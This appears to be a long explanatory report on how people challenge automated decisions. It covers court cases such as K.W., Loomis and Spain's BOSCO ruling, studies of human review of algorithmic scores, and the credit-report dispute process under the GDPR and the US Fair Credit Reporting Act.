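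In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and told the state to improve it and test it regularly. The two sides had agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the state's methods. The court's *Declaratory judgment* extends this to the software, the underlying data and the assessors' training manuals. A full settlement followed that year. The ACLU of Idaho writes that the state has yet to introduce a fair new system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

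### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison referred to his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS did not disclose how the program weighted its inputs, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the accuracy of his scores.

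The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016. A year later, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas summarised the ruling as holding that using such a tool as a "non-determinative factor" in sentencing did not violate due process. Loomis could also check the answers and the criminal record the program used. He had complained that he could not verify his score. Stewart gives this as the reason he lost, but the court did not rule against him on that ground.

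Houston's school district had tried a similar defence, arguing that a hearing officer was free to ignore the EVAAS score. Smith did not believe it, because the district's own policy listed low scores as grounds for not renewing a contract. The different results seem to depend largely on how much the score counted. This gives agencies an incentive to call their scores advisory, because they then have a better chance of keeping the formula secret. The person affected then has to find out how the official actually used the score.

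### The code behind a Spanish energy subsidy

Poorer households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity suppliers use BOSCO, a government computer program, to check whether applicants qualify. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical documents and source code. Spain's transparency council decided that the ministry should release the specification, the test results and other documents about how the program worked, but not the code.

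Two courts upheld that decision, for reasons set out in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). They held that intellectual property law protects the state's software as well as a company's. They also accepted a government official's warning that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and break into connected databases, which hold tax records and sensitive data, such as people's disabilities. The state's lawyer argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and that people could still challenge the official decision it led to. In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), Civio called intellectual property an excuse.

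On September 11, 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the ministry must provide the code. According to a published summary of the judgment, the court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities. OBSERVACOM's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* reports that the state cannot use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

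At the hearing, Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare this with the conditions in the law. This comparison is probably the best use of source code in a dispute. A refused household can appeal without the code, but it may never discover that the program applies a condition the law does not contain. However, the judgment does not reverse anyone's refusal, and it came about seven years after the original request. It also rests on a right to public information, so it gives people little help against a private lender.

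### Stewart's 168 cases

To see how often access makes a difference, Stewart collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, including *K.W.*, *Loomis* and the SafeRent lawsuit. He recorded what evidence the challengers had obtained about the system and whether they had succeeded, counting settlements of at least $50,000 as successes. Of these disputes, 120 had ended.

| Access to evidence | Successful | Resolved cases | Success rate |
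|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 51 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 58 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 109 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 11 | 9% |

All six losses with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart says the plaintiffs had detailed evidence about the platforms' algorithms but lost because of Section 230, an American law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Challengers also lost all four cases in which they had received detailed reasons but no access to evidence.

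The difference in success rates is large, but it does not show that people who lacked access would have won with it. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong, and companies sometimes settle to keep damaging documents out of court. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and calls his result diagnostic, not causal, because it shows where cases fail but does not predict how they would have ended with more evidence. He argues for access on grounds of fairness, since a claim should fail because the evidence does not support it, rather than because the person could not get that evidence.

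Stewart's coding is another reason for caution. He coded all the cases himself, and when he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47. This shows that he was consistent, but not that another researcher would agree. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. This rule tends to put stronger cases in the group with access, so it may account for part of the difference.

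The group without access is also very small, and its size is uncertain because Stewart's appendix lists 14 resolved cases without access, but the main text describes three of them as having had it. Whether the group has 14 cases or 11, only one succeeded, after a public outcry over mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in California. Three of the failures were disputes with Uber or Lyft in which arbitration clauses kept the claims out of court, so better evidence might not have helped.

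### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a legal right to "counterfactual interrogation", which means testing how different inputs would change a system's output. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered inputs, and for each she would see a score, its margin of uncertainty and her percentile rank.

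The decision-maker would have to keep the version that made the decision. If it had not, there would be a presumption in the person's favour. She would have grounds for appeal if a change that should be irrelevant reversed the decision or moved her by more than 15 percentile points. The decision-maker would then have to justify the difference.

In Stewart's invented example, an employer rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This suggests that the system penalises age, and under Stewart's scheme the employer would have to explain why, even though the result does not prove that she should have got the job. Stewart deliberately sets a lower standard than the one Freiesleben and colleagues set for reversing a decision.

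Stewart answers the most obvious objection, that people could use the tests to game the system, by arguing that 50 queries are too few to map a complicated model. If an input has 1,000 possible values and the system answers only yes or no, finding the cut-off takes about ten queries, because each query halves the remaining range. Fifty queries would find the cut-offs for about five inputs but would not show how the inputs interact. Stewart also points out that American housing campaigners have sent out pairs of testers since 1968 without causing widespread gaming.

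This reply is good for a model with 50 inputs, but not for a short scorecard, which people can work out from a few queries. For fraud detection, where gaming would do the most harm, he would let only licensed representatives or regulators run tests.

A company might also rig the test version of its system, for example by making it ignore race and age while the real system does not. Stewart compares this to cheating on car emissions tests and proposes unannounced audits and penalties.

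Trade secrets and privacy pose less of a problem, because the person would see neither the model's internals nor anyone else's data. But this also limits what she can prove. Stewart himself lists comparison with similar cases as one of the main uses of evidence, and she could learn little from a percentile rank about how the lender treated a particular neighbour with the same income. To make that comparison, she would still need an authority or court that can examine confidential files, as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment provides for disputed trade secrets.

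### Who files, and how soon

Usually the decision subject files the challenge, alone or through a representative. Organisations can sometimes act too. A union brought the Houston case, and Civio could request BOSCO's code without acting for a refused applicant. Individuals can also sometimes sue for a larger group, as in Idaho, where 16 people sued on behalf of about 3,600 participants. Under the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to the data protection authority on their behalf.

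The deadline for a challenge can pass before the evidence arrives. In Idaho, participants had 28 days to appeal after receiving the decision on their service plan. The GDPR sets no deadline for contesting an automated decision under Article 22, but it normally gives companies a month to answer a request for personal data. Someone who requested her records on the day of a refusal could still be waiting for them when a 28-day deadline under another law ran out. She would be safer requesting the records at once, filing a short objection before the deadline and asking to add evidence later. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting the period only when the person has received her records.

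### Who has to prove what

The challenger can reasonably be expected to prove facts about her own life, such as her rent payments or a diagnosis. It is harder to justify making her prove how a system processed her data, because the decision-maker has the records. If the decision-maker has deleted the logs, it benefits from a rule that the challenger must prove every error. Stewart would reverse that rule, so that missing records counted against the decision-maker.

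People also need to know what they have to prove. In Idaho, a manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so the manager relied on her own judgment. She expected medical or psychological reports about the individual, but when she refused an increase, she did not tell people why. Winmill ordered the department to define the standard, describe the documents it required and give reasons for its refusals. He expected clear standards to make hearings faster, and thought the savings could offset the cost of writing them.

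### What happens during the appeal

A long appeal does less damage if the decision takes effect only after the appeal ends. In *K.W.*, the court restored the participants' budgets to their level before July 2011 and barred further reductions until the state sent proper notices. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that an appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

Delaying a decision also has a drawback. Suppose an agency cuts the benefits of 100 people by $500 a month, all of them appeal, and the appeals take four months. If 30 of the cuts are wrong, applying them immediately withholds $60,000 from people entitled to it. Suspending all 100 cuts pays $140,000 to people who are not entitled to it, though the agency may recover some of it. The second figure is larger, but paying someone four months late does not undo the harm if they had to go without care.

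Suspending a decision only helps people who already have what the decision would take away. A court can keep a benefit going, but an applicant like Mary Louis needs the landlord to hold the apartment, and the landlord loses rent while it is empty.

### Why people do not appeal

The Idaho case contains unusually direct evidence of what stops people from appealing. In March 2015, almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. In 2009, the state had stopped paying service coordinators specifically to advocate for people's unmet needs. When a lawyer asked a state manager how appeals got filed for people with nobody to help them, the manager said she was not aware that the state did anything.

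Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, said that for an appeal she had to collect documents, find and prepare witnesses, and attend hearings that usually lasted two to four hours. Relatives and guardians often did not know the rules or which documents mattered, so they would have needed far longer. Most of her clients could not read the notice, and none could have handled an appeal without help. Winmill ruled that the state could not just hope for volunteers. Before confirming a reduced budget, it had to have a commitment from someone competent to help the participant appeal.

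This was testimony in a lawsuit about people with severe difficulties, so it cannot show how many wrong decisions go unchallenged elsewhere. But some of the obstacles had little to do with disability. People got no reasons, did not know what they had to prove and could not pay anyone to help. Stewart adds that people without obvious evidence may not realise they have a claim, and that lawyers may turn down those who do. Help can make a difference even without access to the software, as it did in Monica Douglas's second appeal.

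Investigating the software itself is usually too expensive for one person. In *K.W.*, Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234.26 for the plaintiffs' lawyers, which did not cover their work on the motions he was deciding. That is about $111 for each of the roughly 3,600 participants, but much of the work would have been needed even if only one of them had sued.

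## What the human reviewer does

Employees who reviewed disability budgets in Idaho raised most of them, while the employee who answered Mary Louis claimed to have no power to change anything. A person responded in both cases, so what the reviewer can do matters more than whether the reviewer is human.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, since otherwise she can only relay the decision. She also needs the expertise to notice possible errors, which for a refused loan means knowing how lenders judge risk and roughly what the score measures. Machine learning makes this harder. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, explains that engineers built older expert systems from rules that a professional could read and question. A predictive model derives its rules from data, and professionals may have to infer them from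 its inputs and outputs.

Reviewers need time as much as skill. A reviewer with 40 cases in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each. If it takes 25 minutes to read a file properly, she can read fewer than half of the 40 files, and the quickest way to deal with the rest is to uphold the original decision. Health insurers have been accused of signing off denials in much less than ten minutes.

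She should also be independent, which means at least that she did not make the first decision and that her employer does not count reversals against her. She needs the whole file, including the documents the decision subject sent in and the records the score was based on. And she needs a clear standard to judge by, which Idaho's budget manager lacked.

If one condition is missing, the others can be useless. An expert with plenty of time will still uphold a mistaken refusal if the only debt figure in her file is wrong.

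### A fresh decision or a check of the procedure

Organisations also differ in what they ask a reviewer to do. In a procedural check, she asks whether the organisation followed its own rules, for example whether it ran the right version of the software and considered the documents it had. In a fresh decision, she sets the first result aside and decides the case again on the evidence now available.

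A human reviewer may check only whether the lender followed its procedure, or may decide the application afresh. The scorecard applicant, whose lender had the wrong debt on record, would lose under a procedural check, because the lender ran the right program on the figure in its records. A reviewer who decided afresh would look at her proof of what she owed, correct the figure and approve the loan.

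Some reviews fall in between, because the reviewer asks only whether the original decision was reasonable. That favours the decision-maker in close cases, where reasonable people could disagree.

Fresh decisions have drawbacks too. They cost more, and they can treat similar people differently, since two reviewers may give the same references different weight. If the reviewer may also make the result worse, someone who appeals for a larger budget could end up with a smaller one. A procedural check is still useful when nobody can say what the right result was. If an official ignored a document, the person can ask for a proper decision without first proving that the result would change.

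Running the same program again on the same data does not produce a fresh decision in any useful sense. A human review can come close to rerunning the program if the reviewer starts from the score and only looks for reasons to depart from it. Much of the research on whether people can avoid doing this is discouraging.

### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green identifies three conditions in them. The overseer must be able to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead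 of depending on its output.

Green argues that these conditions either don't improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet. American judges can override risk scores, but they have often done so to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed they were correct three times as often as they actually were. In some experiments, explanations increased people's trust in recommendations, even wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

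A plausible reason for this is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green considers it harder to judge the quality of a prediction than to make one.

His other objection is political. If an agency can point to a human overseer, the public worries less about a flawed algorithm, and the overseer takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The companies that supplied the system also blamed the police officers.

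Green would keep a role for people in decisions. He would make agencies justify each algorithm before using it, show by experiment that their staff can oversee it, and submit the plan for public approval. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, he would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

HIIG, a German institute for research on the internet and society, is more optimistic about human reviewers. In a case study of lending, it concluded that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A loan officer probably has the most to add in those cases, but it is also hardest to tell afterwards whether she decided them correctly.

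Green also applies his argument to review after a decision. He objects that it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, that it can be slow, and that reviewers are unlikely to improve the result. Idaho's experience supports the first two objections. For the third, he relies on research about people who made an initial decision or prediction with a machine's advice and had no complaint to consider.

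### Child-welfare staff who saw faulty scores

The best evidence for human oversight comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score between 1 and 20. When the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the report got a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

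A fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the program displayed some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with how staff had handled 11,802 reports.

Staff often noticed when the program had underestimated a risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Of the reports investigated in that range, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had recognised families with a real need, rather than merely guessing the correct score.

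Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, which is the mistake a family would want to contest. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label. The share was lower for reports that should not have had the label, but it was still 57%. Below the highest scores, staff reacted much less clearly to overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons why staff caught as many errors as they did. The staff had heard the phone call, and they could open the original records, which contained the correct history even when the program had read zeros. They had also done the job before there was a score. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so they could not tell which mattered. They ask whether people hired after the program was introduced would do as well.

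### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment on oversight by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the experiment, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do, using details such as age, education and income. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, which a "fair" version left out. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

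The researchers then asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

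Professionals without advice favoured women somewhat. Those with the generic model's advice discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model's advice, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, even though they knew which kind they were getting.

They did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. But even weak influence can produce discrimination. If a tool always prefers the man in each of 100 pairs of equally good applicants, and an overseer follows it 55% of the time, she will choose 55 men and 45 women. She will also override the tool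 45 times, so a high override rate does not prove that oversight works.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override the advice, and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the project, concludes that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends clear guidelines for overriding, continuous monitoring, and data that let decision-makers see their own biases.

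This loyalty to employers is worrying for appeals, because a reviewer may sincerely apply her organisation's policy and never consider that the policy could be the problem. The rest of the experiment is less directly relevant, because no applicant's data were wrong and no rejected applicant could explain why the professional should reconsider.

### Advice from a machine or from a colleague

Public officials may behave differently from bankers. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in their survey experiments. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc still urge researchers to take seriously the biases that algorithms can cause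 in government.

A second experiment tested whether people follow advice selectively. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The two researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. They ran the repeat shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

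The experiments show only that people did not defer to a machine more than to an expert. They do not show that people resist bad advice. This is a reason to hide colleagues' opinions from a reviewer as well as the score. If she can see that a colleague has already refused the application, she may give that opinion as much weight as she would the score.

### Why a complaint changes the task

All of these studies tested oversight of a first decision. They don't settle whether review after a complaint works, because the reviewer then sees a different mix of cases and usually different evidence.

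The mix alone can reverse the result. Take a lender that refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Its reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals she sees but also, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she does more harm than good. If she reviews only the 100 refusals that applicants appeal, and 40 of those are wrong, the same reviewer with the same skill improves the results:

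| | Reviews all 1,000 refusals | Reviews 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals she sees | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong refusals she reverses | 30 | 24 |
| Correct refusals she reverses by mistake | 95 | 6 |
| Wrong decisions at the end, out of 1,000 | 115 | 32 |

At these rates, review helps if more than about one in seven of the refusals she sees is wrong, counting both kinds of mistake equally. The calculation assumes that wrong refusals are much more common among appeals than among refusals in general, which is plausible but not guaranteed. If only five of the 100 appeals had merit, she would correct three mistakes and make nine or ten new ones.

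A complaint can also make the reviewer's job easier. When an applicant sends a bank's letter to prove that she has repaid a loan, the reviewer has to read the letter, correct the figure and recalculate the score, but does not have to predict repayment better than the model. Green's point that people are poor judges of predictions therefore matters little for complaints about wrong data. It matters more when the applicant accepts the data and says only that the model has misjudged her. Complaints about omitted facts fall in between, because it is often easier to confirm such facts than to decide how much they should count.

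Someone reviewing an appeal may have reasons to uphold a refusal that someone overseeing first decisions does not have. Reversing the refusal could embarrass a colleague, cost the organisation money or encourage other people to appeal.

Language models add another uncertainty, because an appeal reviewer might read a model's fluent summary of the file, whereas the Allegheny staff saw a number and the recruiters and lenders saw grades. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that if the Allegheny program had displayed its inputs, staff might have found the fault, or might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. A summary could have either effect. If it leaves out the letter from the bank, a reviewer who reads only the summary won't know that the letter is missing.

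### Designs meant to help

Decision-makers can try to keep the first result from influencing a reviewer by hiding it until she has reached her own view. In experiments that Green cites, asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them an algorithm's suggestion improved the results. Those experiments involved first decisions, whereas on appeal the complaint itself reveals the refusal. A lender could avoid this by giving the reviewer the corrected file as if it were a new application, and showing her the score and the complaint only after she has written down a provisional answer.

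Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overriding an algorithm. In 2021, Green listed this among the practices that researchers still had to evaluate. Its weakness is that it makes disagreeing with the algorithm more work than agreeing with it. For appeals, it would be better to require reasons for every result, including a decision to uphold. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues gives some indirect support for this, because it found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable to others.

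A decision-maker can also test its reviewers by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, as airport security does when it inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. If a reviewer gets 50 planted files with wrong refusals and reverses 30, her detection rate is about 60%, with a margin of error from roughly 46% to 74%. The decision-maker should plant correct refusals too, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. The Allegheny fault was in effect an unplanned test of this kind. It showed that staff were better at noticing underestimates than overestimates, a difference that their overall rate of agreement with the program would not have shown.

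Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 40% of wrong refusals independently of the other, both will miss only 16%. If both start from the same score, or if the second reads the first one's notes, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the share both miss could stay close to 40%. A second reviewer can also increase the number of correct refusals reversed by mistake. If either reviewer can reverse a refusal alone and each mistakenly reverses 10% of the correct ones, together they will reverse up to 19% of them.

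The experiments with bankers and civil servants did not include planted errors or second reviewers, and no trial on real appeals in the research described above supports any of these designs. The preliminary decision has the best evidence and is also inexpensive. Training alone looks like a weak remedy because it reduces automation bias in some respects but does not eliminate it.

### What people want from a review

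Whether a review corrects errors is a separate question from whether people consider it fair. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment on perceived fairness with 267 participants. Each participant read about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had been rejected, and then rated how fair the process was.

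The researchers varied the story. Some participants read an explanation of the refusal, and some read that a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure. The researchers also varied whether and how Kim could appeal. In one version, the bank offered no appeal. In a second, she could object and add information, and the same system would assess the application again. In the third, a different human would make a completely new decision from the information she had already provided.

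Participants rated the procedure as fairer when an appeal was possible. The effect was fairly large (partial eta squared = 0.14), accounting for about 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain. Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect, and a further statistical test favoured no effect over an effect by about seven to one. If anything, participants thought human involvement made the process slightly less consistent and more open to bias, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

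Even with an appeal, participants did not think that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average ratings stayed negative:

| What Kim could do | Could she express her views? | Could she influence the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information; same system decides | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask for a new decision by a different human | −0.65 | −1.30 |

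The two kinds of appeal had similar effects on perceived fairness overall, though participants rated a new decision by a different human as more ethical, again in an unplanned analysis. One appeal offered new information without a new decision-maker, and the other offered a new decision-maker without new information. Because the appeals differed in both respects, their similar effects do not show that participants care little about who reviews a case. Mary Louis needed both new information and a new decision-maker, a combination the experiment did not include.

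The written comments help explain the low ratings. Seventy-five participants wanted more human involvement, and 47 wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with a person. But 47 valued the speed of a process without humans, and 44 commented on the advantages and disadvantages of applying the same standard to everyone. A bank cannot fully satisfy all of them, but it could get closer by automating the easy approvals and using the saved time to talk with people who appeal.

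The participants judged somebody else's imaginary loan, so people who have lost a home or a benefit may react differently. The results are also not entirely consistent with earlier research. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and others in which no appeal design made people consider a decision fairer.

### When a fair process misses the error

Nobody in the Yurrita experiment decided Kim's appeal, so the experiment cannot show which procedure would have corrected a mistake. A procedure can easily satisfy applicants while leaving most mistakes uncorrected. One lender might have a sympathetic employee phone every applicant who appeals but reverse only five of 40 wrong refusals. Another might check the disputed records, send a curt letter and reverse 30 of 40. Applicants could well prefer the first lender, particularly if they never find out that it wrongly refused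 them.

Perceived fairness still has value of its own, because someone who has had a proper hearing may find it easier to accept a correct refusal and may trust the procedure enough to use it again. But she may also accept a wrong refusal and give up a further appeal she would have won. Green's worry that a human overseer falsely reassures the public applies here to a single applicant.

A decision-maker with enough appeals could measure both. It could assign complaints at random to two review procedures, ask the applicants how fair they found the process, and later have a separate team establish which of the original refusals were wrong. To reliably tell a procedure that corrects 60% of wrong refusals from one that corrects 75%, it would need about 150 wrong refusals in each group. It would also have to count the correct refusals that each procedure reversed. Disputes about wrong data would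 suit such a trial best, because documents can usually settle them. When an applicant disputes the model's estimate of whether she would repay, even the separate team may not know the right answer.

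## Correcting the error in one case and in the system

Suppose a reviewer agrees that the scorecard applicant owes €3,000, not €9,000. Approving her loan doesn't correct the wrong figure at its source. Other companies may also have received the figure, and its cause may have affected other people. Say her old bank sends a credit bureau a file every month, and a software fault once stopped the bank from marking 400 repaid loans, including hers, as closed.

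| Stage | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New decision | The lender scores her again with the right debt and approves her | Her record changes but the refusal stands, or the offer has expired |
| Correction at the source | The bank marks her loan as repaid and the bureau updates its copy | The bureau corrects its copy, and the bank's next file brings the mistake back |
| Notice to recipients | Every company that received the wrong debt gets the right one | Nobody tells them, or she has to work out who they are |
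| Compensation | Somebody pays for the dearer loan she took in the meantime | She cannot prove the loss, or the lender, bureau and bank blame each other |
| Search for others | The bank finds the other 399 loans, and lenders reopen the refusals that depended on them | The bank treats her complaint as a one-off |

No organisation controls all five stages. The lender can reverse its refusal but cannot edit the bank's records. The bank can correct its records but does not know which lenders have refused her.

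The GDPR covers most of the stages. A person can have wrong data corrected and demand that a company restrict its use of disputed data while it checks their accuracy. After a correction, the company must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The person can also claim compensation. No article expressly requires the bank to look for the other 399 people, though the bank's general duty to keep data accurate arguably does.

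### The path of an American dispute

In the United States, someone who finds a wrong entry in her credit report, perhaps because a refusal notice mentioned it, can dispute it for free. The main rules are in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, at *§ 1681i* of the U.S. Code.

1. She tells the credit bureau what is wrong. It then has 30 days to investigate, and up to 15 more if she sends relevant information during that time.
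2. Within five business days, the bureau must notify the company that supplied the entry, usually a lender, and pass on "all relevant information" that she sent.
3. The supplier must investigate, review what it received and report back, under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681s–2*. If the entry is wrong or incomplete, the supplier must also tell the other nationwide bureaus to which it sent the data.
4. The bureau must correct or delete an entry that is wrong or incomplete, or that nobody can verify.
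5. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau must send her the result and, if anything has changed, a revised report.

The rule about unverifiable entries favors her because she does not have to prove that an entry is false if the supplier cannot show that it is true. But a supplier may "verify" an entry simply by comparing it with its own database. In the example, the bank's database also lists the loan as open, so the records would match and the error would remain.

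The bureau can also end an investigation early if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous, for example because she sent too little information. It must tell her why and what is missing. If she loses, she can add a short statement to her file, and later reports must note that she disputes the entry. Her statement could persuade a loan officer, but the section does not require a scoring program to use it.

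She still has work to do after a successful dispute. The bureau tells earlier recipients of her report about a deletion only if she asks and names them. They must also have received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. She also has to apply for the loan again or persuade the lender to reopen her case.

She can send the dispute to the supplier instead, but this can weaken a later claim for compensation. Consumers generally cannot sue a supplier under the Act for providing wrong data, only for mishandling a dispute that a bureau has passed on. The Act also restricts defamation and negligence claims over information in credit reports unless someone acted with malice or intent to injure. A consumer who may want to sue should therefore file with the bureau, even if she has already complained to the supplier.

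### How a letter becomes a code

Bureaus and suppliers exchange disputes through e-OSCAR, a system the bureaus built. A page for software buyers, Switch Labs' *e-OSCAR*, explains that an agent picks one or more of 29 main codes and can add a line or two of text. One code means the consumer says the account isn't hers. If the scorecard applicant sent a letter from her bank confirming the date of her last payment, the supplier might receive only a code for "account closed".

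A 2012 CFPB study found that the bureaus settled about 15% of disputed items themselves and passed the other 85% to suppliers. According to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, the study also found that suppliers might not be getting the documents consumers had sent. The bureaus have since made it possible to attach documents to a dispute, so the codes no longer have to replace them, but bureau staff still have to forward the letter and supplier staff have to read it.

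In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, one of the three largest credit bureaus. According to Cento Law's *e-OSCAR*, the CFPB alleged that Experian had not properly investigated disputes or deleted wrong or unverified entries. The law firm, which is writing for potential clients, argues that the coding system often prevents a meaningful investigation.

Corrections can also go wrong after the consumer has won. The CFPB (2023) often heard from consumers that different bureaus had given them different results, or that a bureau had changed the wrong information.

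### The federal accuracy study

In a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested the dispute process on a national sample of 1,001 randomly selected consumers. A researcher helped each consumer check their reports from the three largest credit bureaus and encouraged them to dispute errors that could affect their credit. The figures below come from the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), which also includes a follow-up to the study.

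| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Saw a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan | 52 | 5% |

The 5% figure is the most useful one for someone refused a loan. The bureaus held files on about 200 million people, so 5% would be about 10 million, with a margin of error from roughly 8 to 13 million. Most people whose scores changed gained or lost fewer than 20 points.

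The 21% is a less reliable measure of error. It may include accurate entries that a bureau deleted because the supplier did not verify them, and it leaves out mistakes that a supplier confirmed as accurate. People may also have overlooked errors in their favour. But participants had help, so fewer people would probably find and dispute the same errors on their own.

About a year later, the researchers interviewed 121 of the 179 participants who had disputed an entry that stayed unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, but 84, or almost 70%, still thought that at least one entry was wrong. If the 58 people who were not interviewed felt the same way, about 124 of the 262 participants who had disputed something, or nearly half, still thought their files contained an error.

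Their belief may be mistaken, since nobody independently checked the entries. But many people lacked the information they needed to judge the result. Of the 121, 49 said they had never received a notice that an entry would stay. Another 56 remembered a notice, but 29 of them said it contained no explanation. Half of the 84 planned to give up, most often because the error did not matter enough or they were not interested in pursuing it. The next most common reason was lack of time.

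Corrections usually lasted. A year later, a deleted negative entry had reappeared in only two of 202 corrected files. The law forbids a bureau from restoring a deleted entry unless the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate. So if the bank in the example keeps sending the old debt, the bureau should block it.

### Six million complaints

The study is more than a decade old, and the latest official figures cover complaints to the CFPB instead. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2024 and nearly 19 times as many as in 2019. About 5.8 million concerned credit reports or other consumer reports, such as background checks. Of those the CFPB forwarded, companies closed 51% with only an explanation and 40% with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry. They paid money in 0.02% of cases.

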